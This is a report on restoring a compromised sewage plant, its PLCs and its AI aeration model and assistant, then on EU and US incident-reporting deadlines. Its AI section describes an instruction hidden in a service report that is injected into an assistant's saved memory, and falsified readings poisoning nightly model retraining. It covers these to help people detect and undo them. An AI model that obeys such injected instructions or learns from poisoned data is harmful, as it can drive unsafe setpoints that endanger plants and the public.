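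The vendor should give this warning by phone as well as by email, because an intruder may be able to read or block its email. It should use numbers already on file, so that operators can call back and check that the warning is real. The call shouldn't wait for formal legal notices, which have their own deadlines. If the suspicion is wrong, each operator will have spent about €30 and a few minutes taking meter readings.

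## Restoring the plant and returning the AI to service

A plant can run normally while an intruder still has a working password. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide by Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026), describes a simulation of this on a small laboratory production line. While nobody was there, the simulated intruder used a stolen login and the factory's own engineering software to change which product a conveyor made. Each time staff came back, they cleared the rejected parts, corrected the selection and restarted the line. It ran properly until they left, and then the intruder changed the selection again.

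According to SANS, a security training organisation, a recovery is complete only after staff have restored the data and checked that the equipment behaves correctly and runs on current settings.

### Dating the start of the intrusion

The date the intrusion began determines which backups, models and readings staff can still use. It falls between the last date on which investigators can show that the plant's systems were uncompromised and the first date with a sign of the intruder. That first sign is often an odd login, days or weeks before anything goes wrong in the water.

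In the laboratory case, nobody could date the changes at first because the data historian did not record which product was selected. An engineer added that value and saw that it had been changing outside staffed hours. An analyst then compared the changes with recordings of remote sessions and found that the changes matched sessions from one employee's account.

Official warnings can also help. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury list the internet addresses that the Iranian-affiliated attackers used and the months when they used them. The earliest entries date from January 2025, more than a year before the disruption the agencies describe. A plant that keeps only one month of logs can't check for visits that old. A match doesn't prove an intrusion, and the agencies advise investigating an address before blocking it.

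In another laboratory scenario, the team searched the previous three weeks and found no further use of a stolen account. If an intrusion began three weeks ago, a search of that length can miss its start. Investigators should search back to the last date someone verified the plant. If the logs don't reach that far, they should assume that the intrusion began right after that verification.

### Controllers first

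Staff should first test the interlocks physically, for example by lifting the float switch and watching whether the pump responds. An engineer should then use a clean computer to read the program from each PLC and compare it with the known-good copy.

The federal agencies' July update tells owners to include reusable code modules, which Rockwell calls add-on instructions, in their checks. A program may use one module in many places, so a change inside the module can alter all of them while the main diagram looks the same. The agencies also recommend checking the input and output configuration, which determines what signal each terminal carries.

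Comparing programs would have found nothing in the laboratory case, because the intruder only chose another valid product and left the program unchanged. At a sewage works, the comparison therefore has to cover stored values too, such as setpoint limits, alarm thresholds, sensor scaling and the fallback schedule.

The laboratory team reset the PLC to its factory state anyway, loaded the stored program and verified its checksum, which serves the same purpose as a hash. Resetting and reloading the PLC gives more assurance than a comparison alone, which relies on a suspect device to report its own contents. The team planned an outage of about four hours. A busy aeration basin may not tolerate that long without air, so the crew would need to run the blowers by hand or swap in a spare PLC prepared on the bench.

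### Checking a backup before loading it

NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) recommends storing a hash of each backup and checking it before restoration. A backup made after the intruder altered the PLC will pass this check but still contain the malicious program, so the backup's date matters as much as its hash.

Backups that copy every change in real time are the least useful here, because they also copy the intruder's changes. An offline copy is safer but may be old. For example, if the integrator corrected a pump fault in April but never filed the new version, restoring the March copy brings the fault back, and staff may mistake it for another attack. An engineer should therefore list every approved change since the backup and reapply each one by hand. NIST suggests keeping printed logic, wiring diagrams and descriptions of how each process should behave, which make this much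 easier.

The engineer should load the backup on a spare PLC before using it in the plant. ASD's ACSC (2025) also wants operators to be able to rebuild vital systems completely, in case they can't trust the ordinary backups or doubt that they have removed the intruder. A rebuild takes longer, but I expect a plant with no verified copy to need one because it has nothing sound to restore.

### Displays, modems, workstations and passwords

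Staff should restore the engineering workstation first, because they use it to check everything else. In the laboratory case, the investigators had taken the only laptop with the PLC software, and the team could not verify anything until the manufacturer transferred the licence. NIST advises keeping the software, cables and licences on site.

The federal agencies advise reinstalling any display, modem or workstation that the attackers appear to have reached, since a scan may miss a hidden access tool. Replacing the device with a spare is often quicker. After a simulated attack on an operator display, Powell and colleagues replaced the display, loaded a validated backup and restarted the line while operators, engineers and security analysts watched. They kept the line disconnected from the office network until the restart had succeeded.

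Staff should change passwords after the rebuild, because the intruder can read any new ones entered on a compromised workstation. They should replace gateway credentials, login tokens, PLC passwords and the credentials for the integrator's accounts. If the intruder may have reached the vendor's signing key, all 40 gateways need a new public key. In two of the three laboratory scenarios, the stolen password worked because an employee had used it elsewhere, once on the office network and once for personal email. Reusing a new password would leave the same weakness.

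### Recalibrating the probes

As after any alarm, staff should take a hand-held reading before they clean or adjust a probe. They should also distrust any calibration made during the intrusion. A technician who saw two probes disagree may have adjusted the accurate one to match a falsified reading. That probe will stay miscalibrated after the intruder has gone, even if the PLC program is sound.

The basin may also need time to recover. If weeks of low oxygen have caused bulking, the plant should stay on conventional control until the sludge settles properly again.

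### The parts of an AI system

CISA tells operators to maintain a known good state and to plan how they would bypass or replace a failed AI system. Its joint principles give no procedure for restoring a compromised model, so the vendor and operator have to write their own procedure, which should cover six parts.

| Part | What to restore | What goes wrong if the vendor skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | A version from before the intrusion whose hash matches a separately stored record | The model keeps choosing harmful setpoints |
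| Training data | Readings that match the separately stored originals | The next retraining recreates the fault |
| Configuration | Verified scaling values, gap-filling software and limits | A sound model receives false readings |
| Assistant's stored memory | Only notes saved before the intrusion | The assistant reads an injected instruction again |
| Connected documents | Files that staff have checked, and a new search index | The assistant finds a deleted report through the old index |
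| Tool permissions | The shortest list the operator will approve | An added permission lets the assistant change equipment |

If altered scaling software still adds 0.5 mg/L to every oxygen reading, restoring only the model file will leave the basin short of air.

Reinstalling the assistant does not remove the service report with the hidden instruction, or a note the assistant saved after reading that report. The note may word the instruction differently, so a search for the original sentence can miss it. It is safer to give investigators a copy of everything the assistant has saved since the intrusion began and then delete it all from the working system.

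### Twenty-one nights of retraining

Suppose the vendor retrains plant 12's aeration model at 2 a.m. every night on the last 90 days of readings. An intruder gets in at noon on 1 June and starts falsifying readings. Staff discover this at noon on 22 June.

| Item | Last one from before the intrusion | Suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | 1 June, 2 a.m. | 21, from 2 to 22 June |
| Readings from each sensor | 1 June, just before noon | 6,048, at one every five minutes |
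| Weekly backups of the PLC program | 31 May | 3, from 7, 14 and 21 June |
| Assistant's saved notes | 1 June, just before noon | All later ones |

The first suspect model's training data included only 14 hours of doubtful readings, or 0.6% of the total. This small share does not justify keeping the model, because contamination of 1% halved the scores of several detectors in the SWaT experiment. By 22 June, the doubtful share of the training data had reached 23%.

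Reloading the model from 1 June will not be a lasting repair if the vendor leaves nightly retraining on. The next training run, 14 hours after discovery, would use the same falsified readings, which would remain in the 90-day window until 20 September. Their influence could last even longer if each night's training starts from the previous night's model.

The vendor should therefore stop retraining, restore the 1 June model and exclude the suspect readings from the training data. The restored system can then be tested against the 120 decisions the 1 June model made between 2 a.m. and noon, before the intruder arrived. Given the same raw readings, the restored model and its software should produce the same 120 setpoints. If any differ, something other than the intended repair has changed.

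### How far back to go

The 1 June model is the right choice only if investigators trust the start date of the intrusion. If the access logs have a gap and the last full check of the plant was on 18 May, the intruder could have got in at any time since that check, and the model from early on 18 May is safer.

Going back two more weeks costs little. If the older model saved 10% less electricity for 90 days, a plant that saves €30 a day would lose €270. With the illustrative loss of €100,000 from a successful attack, the older model is the better choice if the chance that the intruder arrived before 1 June, and that the newer model would therefore cause such a loss, exceeds

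$$\frac{270}{100{,}000} = 0.27\%$$

If the intruder reached the vendor's central data store, models at other plants may also be suspect, with 21 at each of 40 plants, or 840 in total.

### What three weeks of readings are worth

Leaving out 21 days removes the first warm weeks of summer from the model's training data. If a factory began discharging to the sewer on 5 June, the model won't have been trained on the change. The gap is longer than 21 days because readings can be trusted again only after the probes and the data path have passed their checks. Readings from the previous June can fill part of the gap if the plant has not changed much.

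Readings that the intruder did not falsify, which may include laboratory ammonia results and hand-held measurements, can still be poor training data. They may describe a basin that was short of air for three weeks, and a model trained on them could learn that its sluggish bacteria are normal. The vendor should keep all of these readings for the investigation, but it is better not to train on them.

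*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of poisoned text-summarisation models, treats retraining from scratch on cleaned data as the upper limit of recovery, but also tests alternatives that need much less computing. One divides the data into ten parts, trains a model on each and retrains only the models whose part contained poisoned samples. If the vendor divided its 90 days of data by date, the suspect readings would fall into three of the ten parts, but a random division would probably spread them across all ten, and the method would save nothing. An aeration model that retrains every night evidently takes little computing to train, so the vendor may as well start from scratch.

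Joint training is harder to undo. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server, so one plant's poisoned readings can affect the model at all 40 plants. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes an earlier method that recovers the shared model from stored past versions and each site's past updates, so a vendor that keeps only the latest model can't use this method.

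### Returning the AI in stages

A routine update needs only a short time in shadow mode. After a compromise, the AI should repeat the longer periods used for its original release, because the data path, the accounts and the model have all been in doubt. The criteria in the table are suggestions for plant 12.

| Stage | Move on when |
|---|---|
| Conventional control | Investigators have closed the intruder's route, ammonia and settling are normal, and the fallback has passed a test |
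| Shadow mode, 30 days including a storm | Engineers have found no harmful setpoint, and the model's inputs match the PLC's values and daily hand-held checks |
| Approved recommendations, 30 days | Staff have caught a planted error, and every command has a known source |
| Automatic control within narrow limits | The operator agrees in writing to widen the limits |

The two 30-day stages cost at most €1,800 in lost savings. Retraining should stay off during shadow mode, or engineers will be judging a different model each day. The decision to restore the assistant should be separate. It can return with read-only access to checked documents while its other tools stay off.

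Some plants should not return the AI to service. A trouble-free month in shadow mode is not enough if nobody can explain how the intruder got in, or if the vendor can't show which data trained its model. The economics may also have changed. If the AI saves €10,800 a year, but the subscription costs €4,000 and the extra checks since the attack cost €5,200, the net saving is €1,600 a year. If the AI also adds more than 1.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a €100,000 attack, the plant is better off with a conventional ammonia controller. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but a margin this small is hard to justify.

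### Tracing the cause across three firms

A review that starts by looking for someone to blame is likely to stop at the first person seen on camera. In the laboratory case, managers checked the footage after the second night of lost production, saw the operator touching the display shortly before the shift ended, and disciplined the operator for repeated mistakes. Their conclusion was wrong, although the footage was genuine.

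Suppose the plant 12 intruder used the account of a technician who had left the integrator in April. The integrator had not reported the departure, and the operator's gateway accepted the old account without a second login factor. The vendor retrained the AI on every new reading without review, and its staff had attributed two alarms in early June to biofilm and closed them without looking at the probe. Each firm could truthfully blame the other two, so the review needs access to all their logs and a leader from outside all three.

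Each finding should lead to a change with an owner, a date and a test. The laboratory team scheduled a maintenance window for the next day to add a second login factor and a PLC password. The vendor's main change might be to hold new readings for 30 days before training on them. With that delay, none of the 21 models would have learned from falsified readings. But the models would always be a month behind the season, so the vendor might choose a shorter delay and review the data more often.

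### Practising the restoration

NIST recommends regular trial restorations on non-production equipment. In one useful exercise, an engineer receives a blank spare PLC, the offline backup and the printed documents, and is timed on getting the PLC to run a simulated basin. The organiser can then announce that the latest backup is contaminated, so the engineer must find an older one and reapply the missing changes.

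The vendor can practise too. The operator picks a past date at random and asks it for the model, training data and configuration from that day. If the vendor needs a week to find them, it will need at least a week in a real incident.

Operators need to practise manual operation for longer than a switch test takes. ASD's ACSC wants them to be able to isolate vital systems for three months and keep critical services going. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA advises planning for weeks to months of isolated operation, and practising how to replace systems and switch to manual control in case isolation fails. Few small towns can rehearse for three months, but a town can run its plant for one weekend without the vendor's link, including a night shift, and count the staff hours. Three months contain about 13 weekends, so multiplying those hours by 13 gives a rough minimum for the weekends alone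 and shows whether the town has to arrange help from its neighbours.

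## Whom to notify, and by when

The first legal deadlines pass long before a compromised plant is back to normal. In the European Union, separate laws give the maker of a hacked product and the operator of a large plant 24 hours each to send a first notice. In the United States, as of early December 2026, no federal rule in force requires water utilities in general to report a cyberattack as such.

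### The product's maker in the EU

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. These fall on manufacturers, meaning firms that market a product under their own name, so the Irish agency's statement that "all entities" must now report is too broad.

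Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents each trigger a report. A vulnerability is actively exploited when the maker has reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw in its product without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or a customer's network.

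The PLC's manufacturer reports on the PLC, and the vendor in the running example reports on its gateway. The vendor's cloud service counts as part of the product if the vendor is responsible for the service's software and the gateway can't perform one of its functions without the service. A cloud service whose model supplies the gateway's setpoints fits that description, so the vendor may have to report a break-in at the fleet service even if no gateway was compromised.

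The table lists the EU deadlines for all three roles. Unless otherwise noted, each deadline runs from when the reporting firm becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports, and on what | First notice | Fuller notice | Final report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker: exploited flaw (CRA) | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | National response team and ENISA |
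| Maker: severe incident (CRA) | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notice | National response team and ENISA |
| Operator: significant incident (NIS2) | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notice | National response team or authority |
| AI provider: serious incident (AI Act, not yet applicable) | 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases | None fixed | None fixed | Market surveillance authority |

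The maker files once, through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The notice goes to the response team of the country where the maker makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. A maker with no main establishment in the EU files in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its importer, distributor or largest group of users.

The CRA doesn't limit the reporting duty to attacks inside the EU. If a maker learns that an attack in Ohio exploited a flaw in a product it also sells in Germany, it should assume the 24 hours have started.

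According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting duty applies regardless of when the product went on sale, and it continues after support ends. A maker of discontinued PLCs would therefore have to report an exploited flaw that it knows about, even if it never issues a patch. It doesn't have to search its old products for flaws.

Attacks like those of July 2026 are harder to classify. If an installer left a modem open, the weakness is arguably in the installation, not the PLC. But a PLC that lets anyone change its settings without logging in has what looks very much like a product flaw. A maker in doubt can report voluntarily, as can an operator or a researcher. Notifying does not in itself increase the maker's liability, so there is little reason to spend the first day debating how to classify the weakness.

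### The plant's operator in the EU

NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, covers drinking water, waste water and waste management, generally for medium-sized and larger organisations. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. A stoppage of all the lift stations at a sewage works would qualify even if crews prevented a spill, but a single unexplained setpoint that the PLC rejected probably would not.

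*NIS2 Incident Report Templates* (2026), from the compliance software vendor Orbiq, lists the stages in Article 23 of the directive: an early warning, an incident notification, progress reports and a final report. A product vendor's notice under the CRA does not relieve the operator of its own duty to report, and it may go to another country. An AI vendor that manages customers' systems may also fall under NIS2.

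The Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which operators can easily confuse with another amending law of a similar name, is still a proposal. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that it would keep NIS2's triggers and deadlines but send every notice through one EU portal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks with the European Parliament come next. Until those talks end, operators use national channels.

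On 26 May, national governments, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common forms for reporting incidents, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the forms standardise the contents of reports but not the filing process, so a company hit in three countries may still have to file through three portals.

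### The AI provider in the EU

The second amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did change dates. The Council gave it final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk AI systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The date of any guide is worth checking, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* has continued to show August 2026.

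When the duty applies, the provider of a high-risk system will have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if it may have caused a death, according to Latham & Watkins. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Freshfields lists that disruption among the four outcomes that make an incident serious, along with death or serious harm to health, and serious harm to property or the environment. A spill like Maroochy's could therefore qualify even though the pumps eventually ran again.

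The aeration model is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list covers safety components in the supply of water, and a program that saves electricity at a sewage works is probably neither a safety component nor part of water supply. An AI that monitors a drinking-water network for dangerous pressure changes is much more clearly high-risk.

The Commission's draft guidance would also limit the AI Act report to violations of fundamental rights where a sector already has an equivalent reporting duty, such as NIS2. An operator that finds a serious incident would have to tell the AI provider "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The provider must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later investigation. It can comply without leaving a harmful model running by switching the plant to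 its fallback and saving the model, its configuration and its logs before repairing anything.

The developer of the language model behind the assistant may have a separate duty to report. Freshfields notes that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A vendor that builds on such a model should tell the model's developer about the incident, since the developer may not otherwise find out.

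### What US water utilities have to report

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties will not apply until CISA issues a final rule, which it has repeatedly delayed. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It held further public meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026) and then aimed to finalise the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026).

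The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still pending on 10 November. A rule of this size normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so even if the White House had approved it the next day, it would not ordinarily have been in force by early December. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the text is not public and that companies still dispute whom it should cover. The 2024 proposal included water and sewage systems serving more than 3,300 people, which would require Plymouth to report but not Braham.

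Mascellino writes that, for now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. A utility can report voluntarily through CISA's online form, and a federal programme can protect the information from public disclosure. The FBI and EPA also ask victims to contact their local FBI office and file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Owners of Rockwell equipment can report to the company's response team.

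Other laws may still require a report because of what the attack did. A sewage utility's federal discharge permit requires it to report within 24 hours any violation that may endanger health or the environment, whatever the cause, and to report it in writing within five days. State law can add other requirements. For example, Minnesota gives public agencies, including cities, 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the state.

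The US has no general law like the CRA that requires PLC or AI vendors to report exploited flaws to the government. US operators therefore need a contract clause that requires the vendor to warn them within a few hours. European operators need the same clause because the CRA doesn't specify how many hours vendors have to tell customers.

### A timeline for the invented vendor

Suppose the vendor makes its security decisions in Ireland and has customers in the EU and the US. At 7:40 on Monday 2 November 2026, it finds a setpoint that its model did not send. Engineers later establish that an intruder exploited a flaw in the gateway software at two plants, one in Germany and one in Ohio.

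| Date | Vendor | German operator | Ohio operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 Nov | Stops sending setpoints and phones all 40 operators by 7:55 | Switches to the fallback and starts its own clock | Switches to the fallback and can report to the FBI and CISA |
| Tue 3 Nov | Sends early warnings by 7:40 to the Irish response team and ENISA | Sends an early warning by 7:55 if the incident is significant | Reports any dangerous spill under its permit |
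| Thu 5 Nov | Sends the fuller notices | Sends the fuller notice | Would report to CISA if CIRCIA's rule were in force and covered it |
| Thu 12 Nov | Releases a tested fix | Installs it | Installs it |
| Thu 26 Nov | Sends the final report on the flaw | Sends a progress report if the authority asks | No general federal deadline |
| Sat 5 Dec | Sends the final report on the incident | Sends its final report | No general federal deadline |

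The vendor must file two final reports because the event was both an exploited flaw and a severe incident. The deadline for the flaw report depends on when the vendor releases the fix, so delaying the fix until 19 November would move that deadline to 3 December. The deadline for the incident report would stay the same.

The CRA doesn't define the moment of "becoming aware". At 7:40 the vendor had one strange setpoint and no proof of an attack, so it could argue that its 24 hours began later, when the engineers found the flaw. Counting from the first suspicion is safer, and if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the vendor will have spent perhaps an hour on paperwork.

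### What to put in the first notice

A first notice is useful if readers can tell from it whether they are affected and what to do next, even if it doesn't state the cause. ENISA (2026) is a field-by-field guide to the CRA forms. Some answers carry over into the next stage unless the maker updates them, so the maker should reread its early guesses before sending the 72-hour notice.

For the gateway incident, a good first notice would contain:

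- the product, model and software version, with serial numbers if known
- when the event began and when someone noticed it, with the time zone
- what staff have observed, kept separate from what they suspect
- whether they suspect a malicious act
- the number of affected sites, and the countries where the vendor sells the product
- any effect on water, sewage or people, and whether the plants are on fallback or manual operation
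- what the vendor has already done, and what the recipient should do now
- a named contact, a phone number and the time of the next update

The FBI and EPA also want the network addresses of the affected PLCs and any unusual addresses that connected to them. Both belong in the notice to investigators, but other customers need only the unusual addresses.

### Warning customers before a fix exists

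Between 2 and 12 November in the example, the vendor knows about a flaw it can't yet repair. More attackers could learn how to exploit the flaw from a detailed public notice, but if the vendor says nothing, 38 other operators would remain exposed to an intruder who already knows about it.

The vendor can tell users how to protect a plant without explaining the flaw. For example, "Disconnect the gateway and confirm that the PLC is on its stored schedule" protects a basin without revealing which part of the software is weak. Users can follow this instruction because the plant can run without the AI. The CRA requires the maker to inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, of the flaw or incident and of any protective steps they need to take. It does not give the maker general permission to wait for a patch. If the maker is slow, the national response team may inform the users itself.

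How a vendor notifies customers also depends on how many it has and whether it knows who they are. A vendor with 40 known customers can phone them all. A PLC maker may have sold thousands of devices through distributors and not know who owns them, so it has to publish at least the protective steps. It can hold back technical details until owners have had time to install a fix, though attackers may work out some of those details by comparing the old and new software.

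Reports to governments carry a similar risk, because a collection of unfixed flaws is worth stealing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) therefore lets the first response team delay passing a notice to its counterparts in other countries. The danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and restrictions on handling must be insufficient to contain it. In addition, one of these conditions must hold:

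- The maker expects to provide a fix or protective guidance within 72 hours. If it doesn't, the team has to share the notice.
- The notice contains enough information for someone to build an attack.
- A partial notice gives the other countries enough to protect themselves.
- The flaw is part of a coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maker have agreed to wait.

A team can also withhold a notice from a counterpart that can't keep it confidential, or from the shared platform if someone has broken into it. None of this lets the maker delay its own 24-hour notice, and none of it helps if the maker doesn't read a researcher's warnings, as happened at Pudu.

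### Should US water utilities face binding standards?

The July attacks revived an old argument over EPA's authority to regulate cybersecurity at water systems. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, write that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic cybersecurity, and that EPA has no clear authority to impose broad requirements. EPA tried to do so in 2023 with a memo reinterpreting existing rules, but withdrew it after legal challenges and opposition from the water sector. It can still require risk assessments and emergency plans from larger systems, and it can act on critical flaws in an emergency.

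Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have since introduced a bill that proposes tiered standards and $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Kramer and colleagues call it the Water Safety Shield Act, but the file name of the bill's text uses "Water Cyber Shield Act". There is no public sign that Congress had passed it by early December. The federal government has also started a pilot in Texas in which private companies look for weaknesses at no cost to utilities.

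The case for binding rules is that PLCs were still open to the July attackers after a long period of voluntary advice. One utility's neglect can also endanger neighbouring utilities that share its integrator.

Cost is the main objection. About 45,000 US systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many lack the money, staff and expertise to follow a long list of requirements. As Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* reported in August, utilities have been asking for help to deal with the attacks. Spread evenly over the roughly 50,000 systems that Kramer and colleagues count, the bill's money would come to

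$$\frac{\$600{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = \$12{,}000$$

each per year. That wouldn't pay for an employee, but it could cover a gateway and a contractor's visit at many small sites. A fine on a town with two public works staff would leave it with less money and no more expertise.

Kramer and colleagues propose stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. That division makes sense, but small utilities should still have a few binding duties, starting with connecting no PLC directly to the public internet and having a tested way to operate manually. Congress could place part of the first duty on the integrators and vendors who install the connections, because one firm that corrects its standard design would protect many towns that cannot afford a security specialist.
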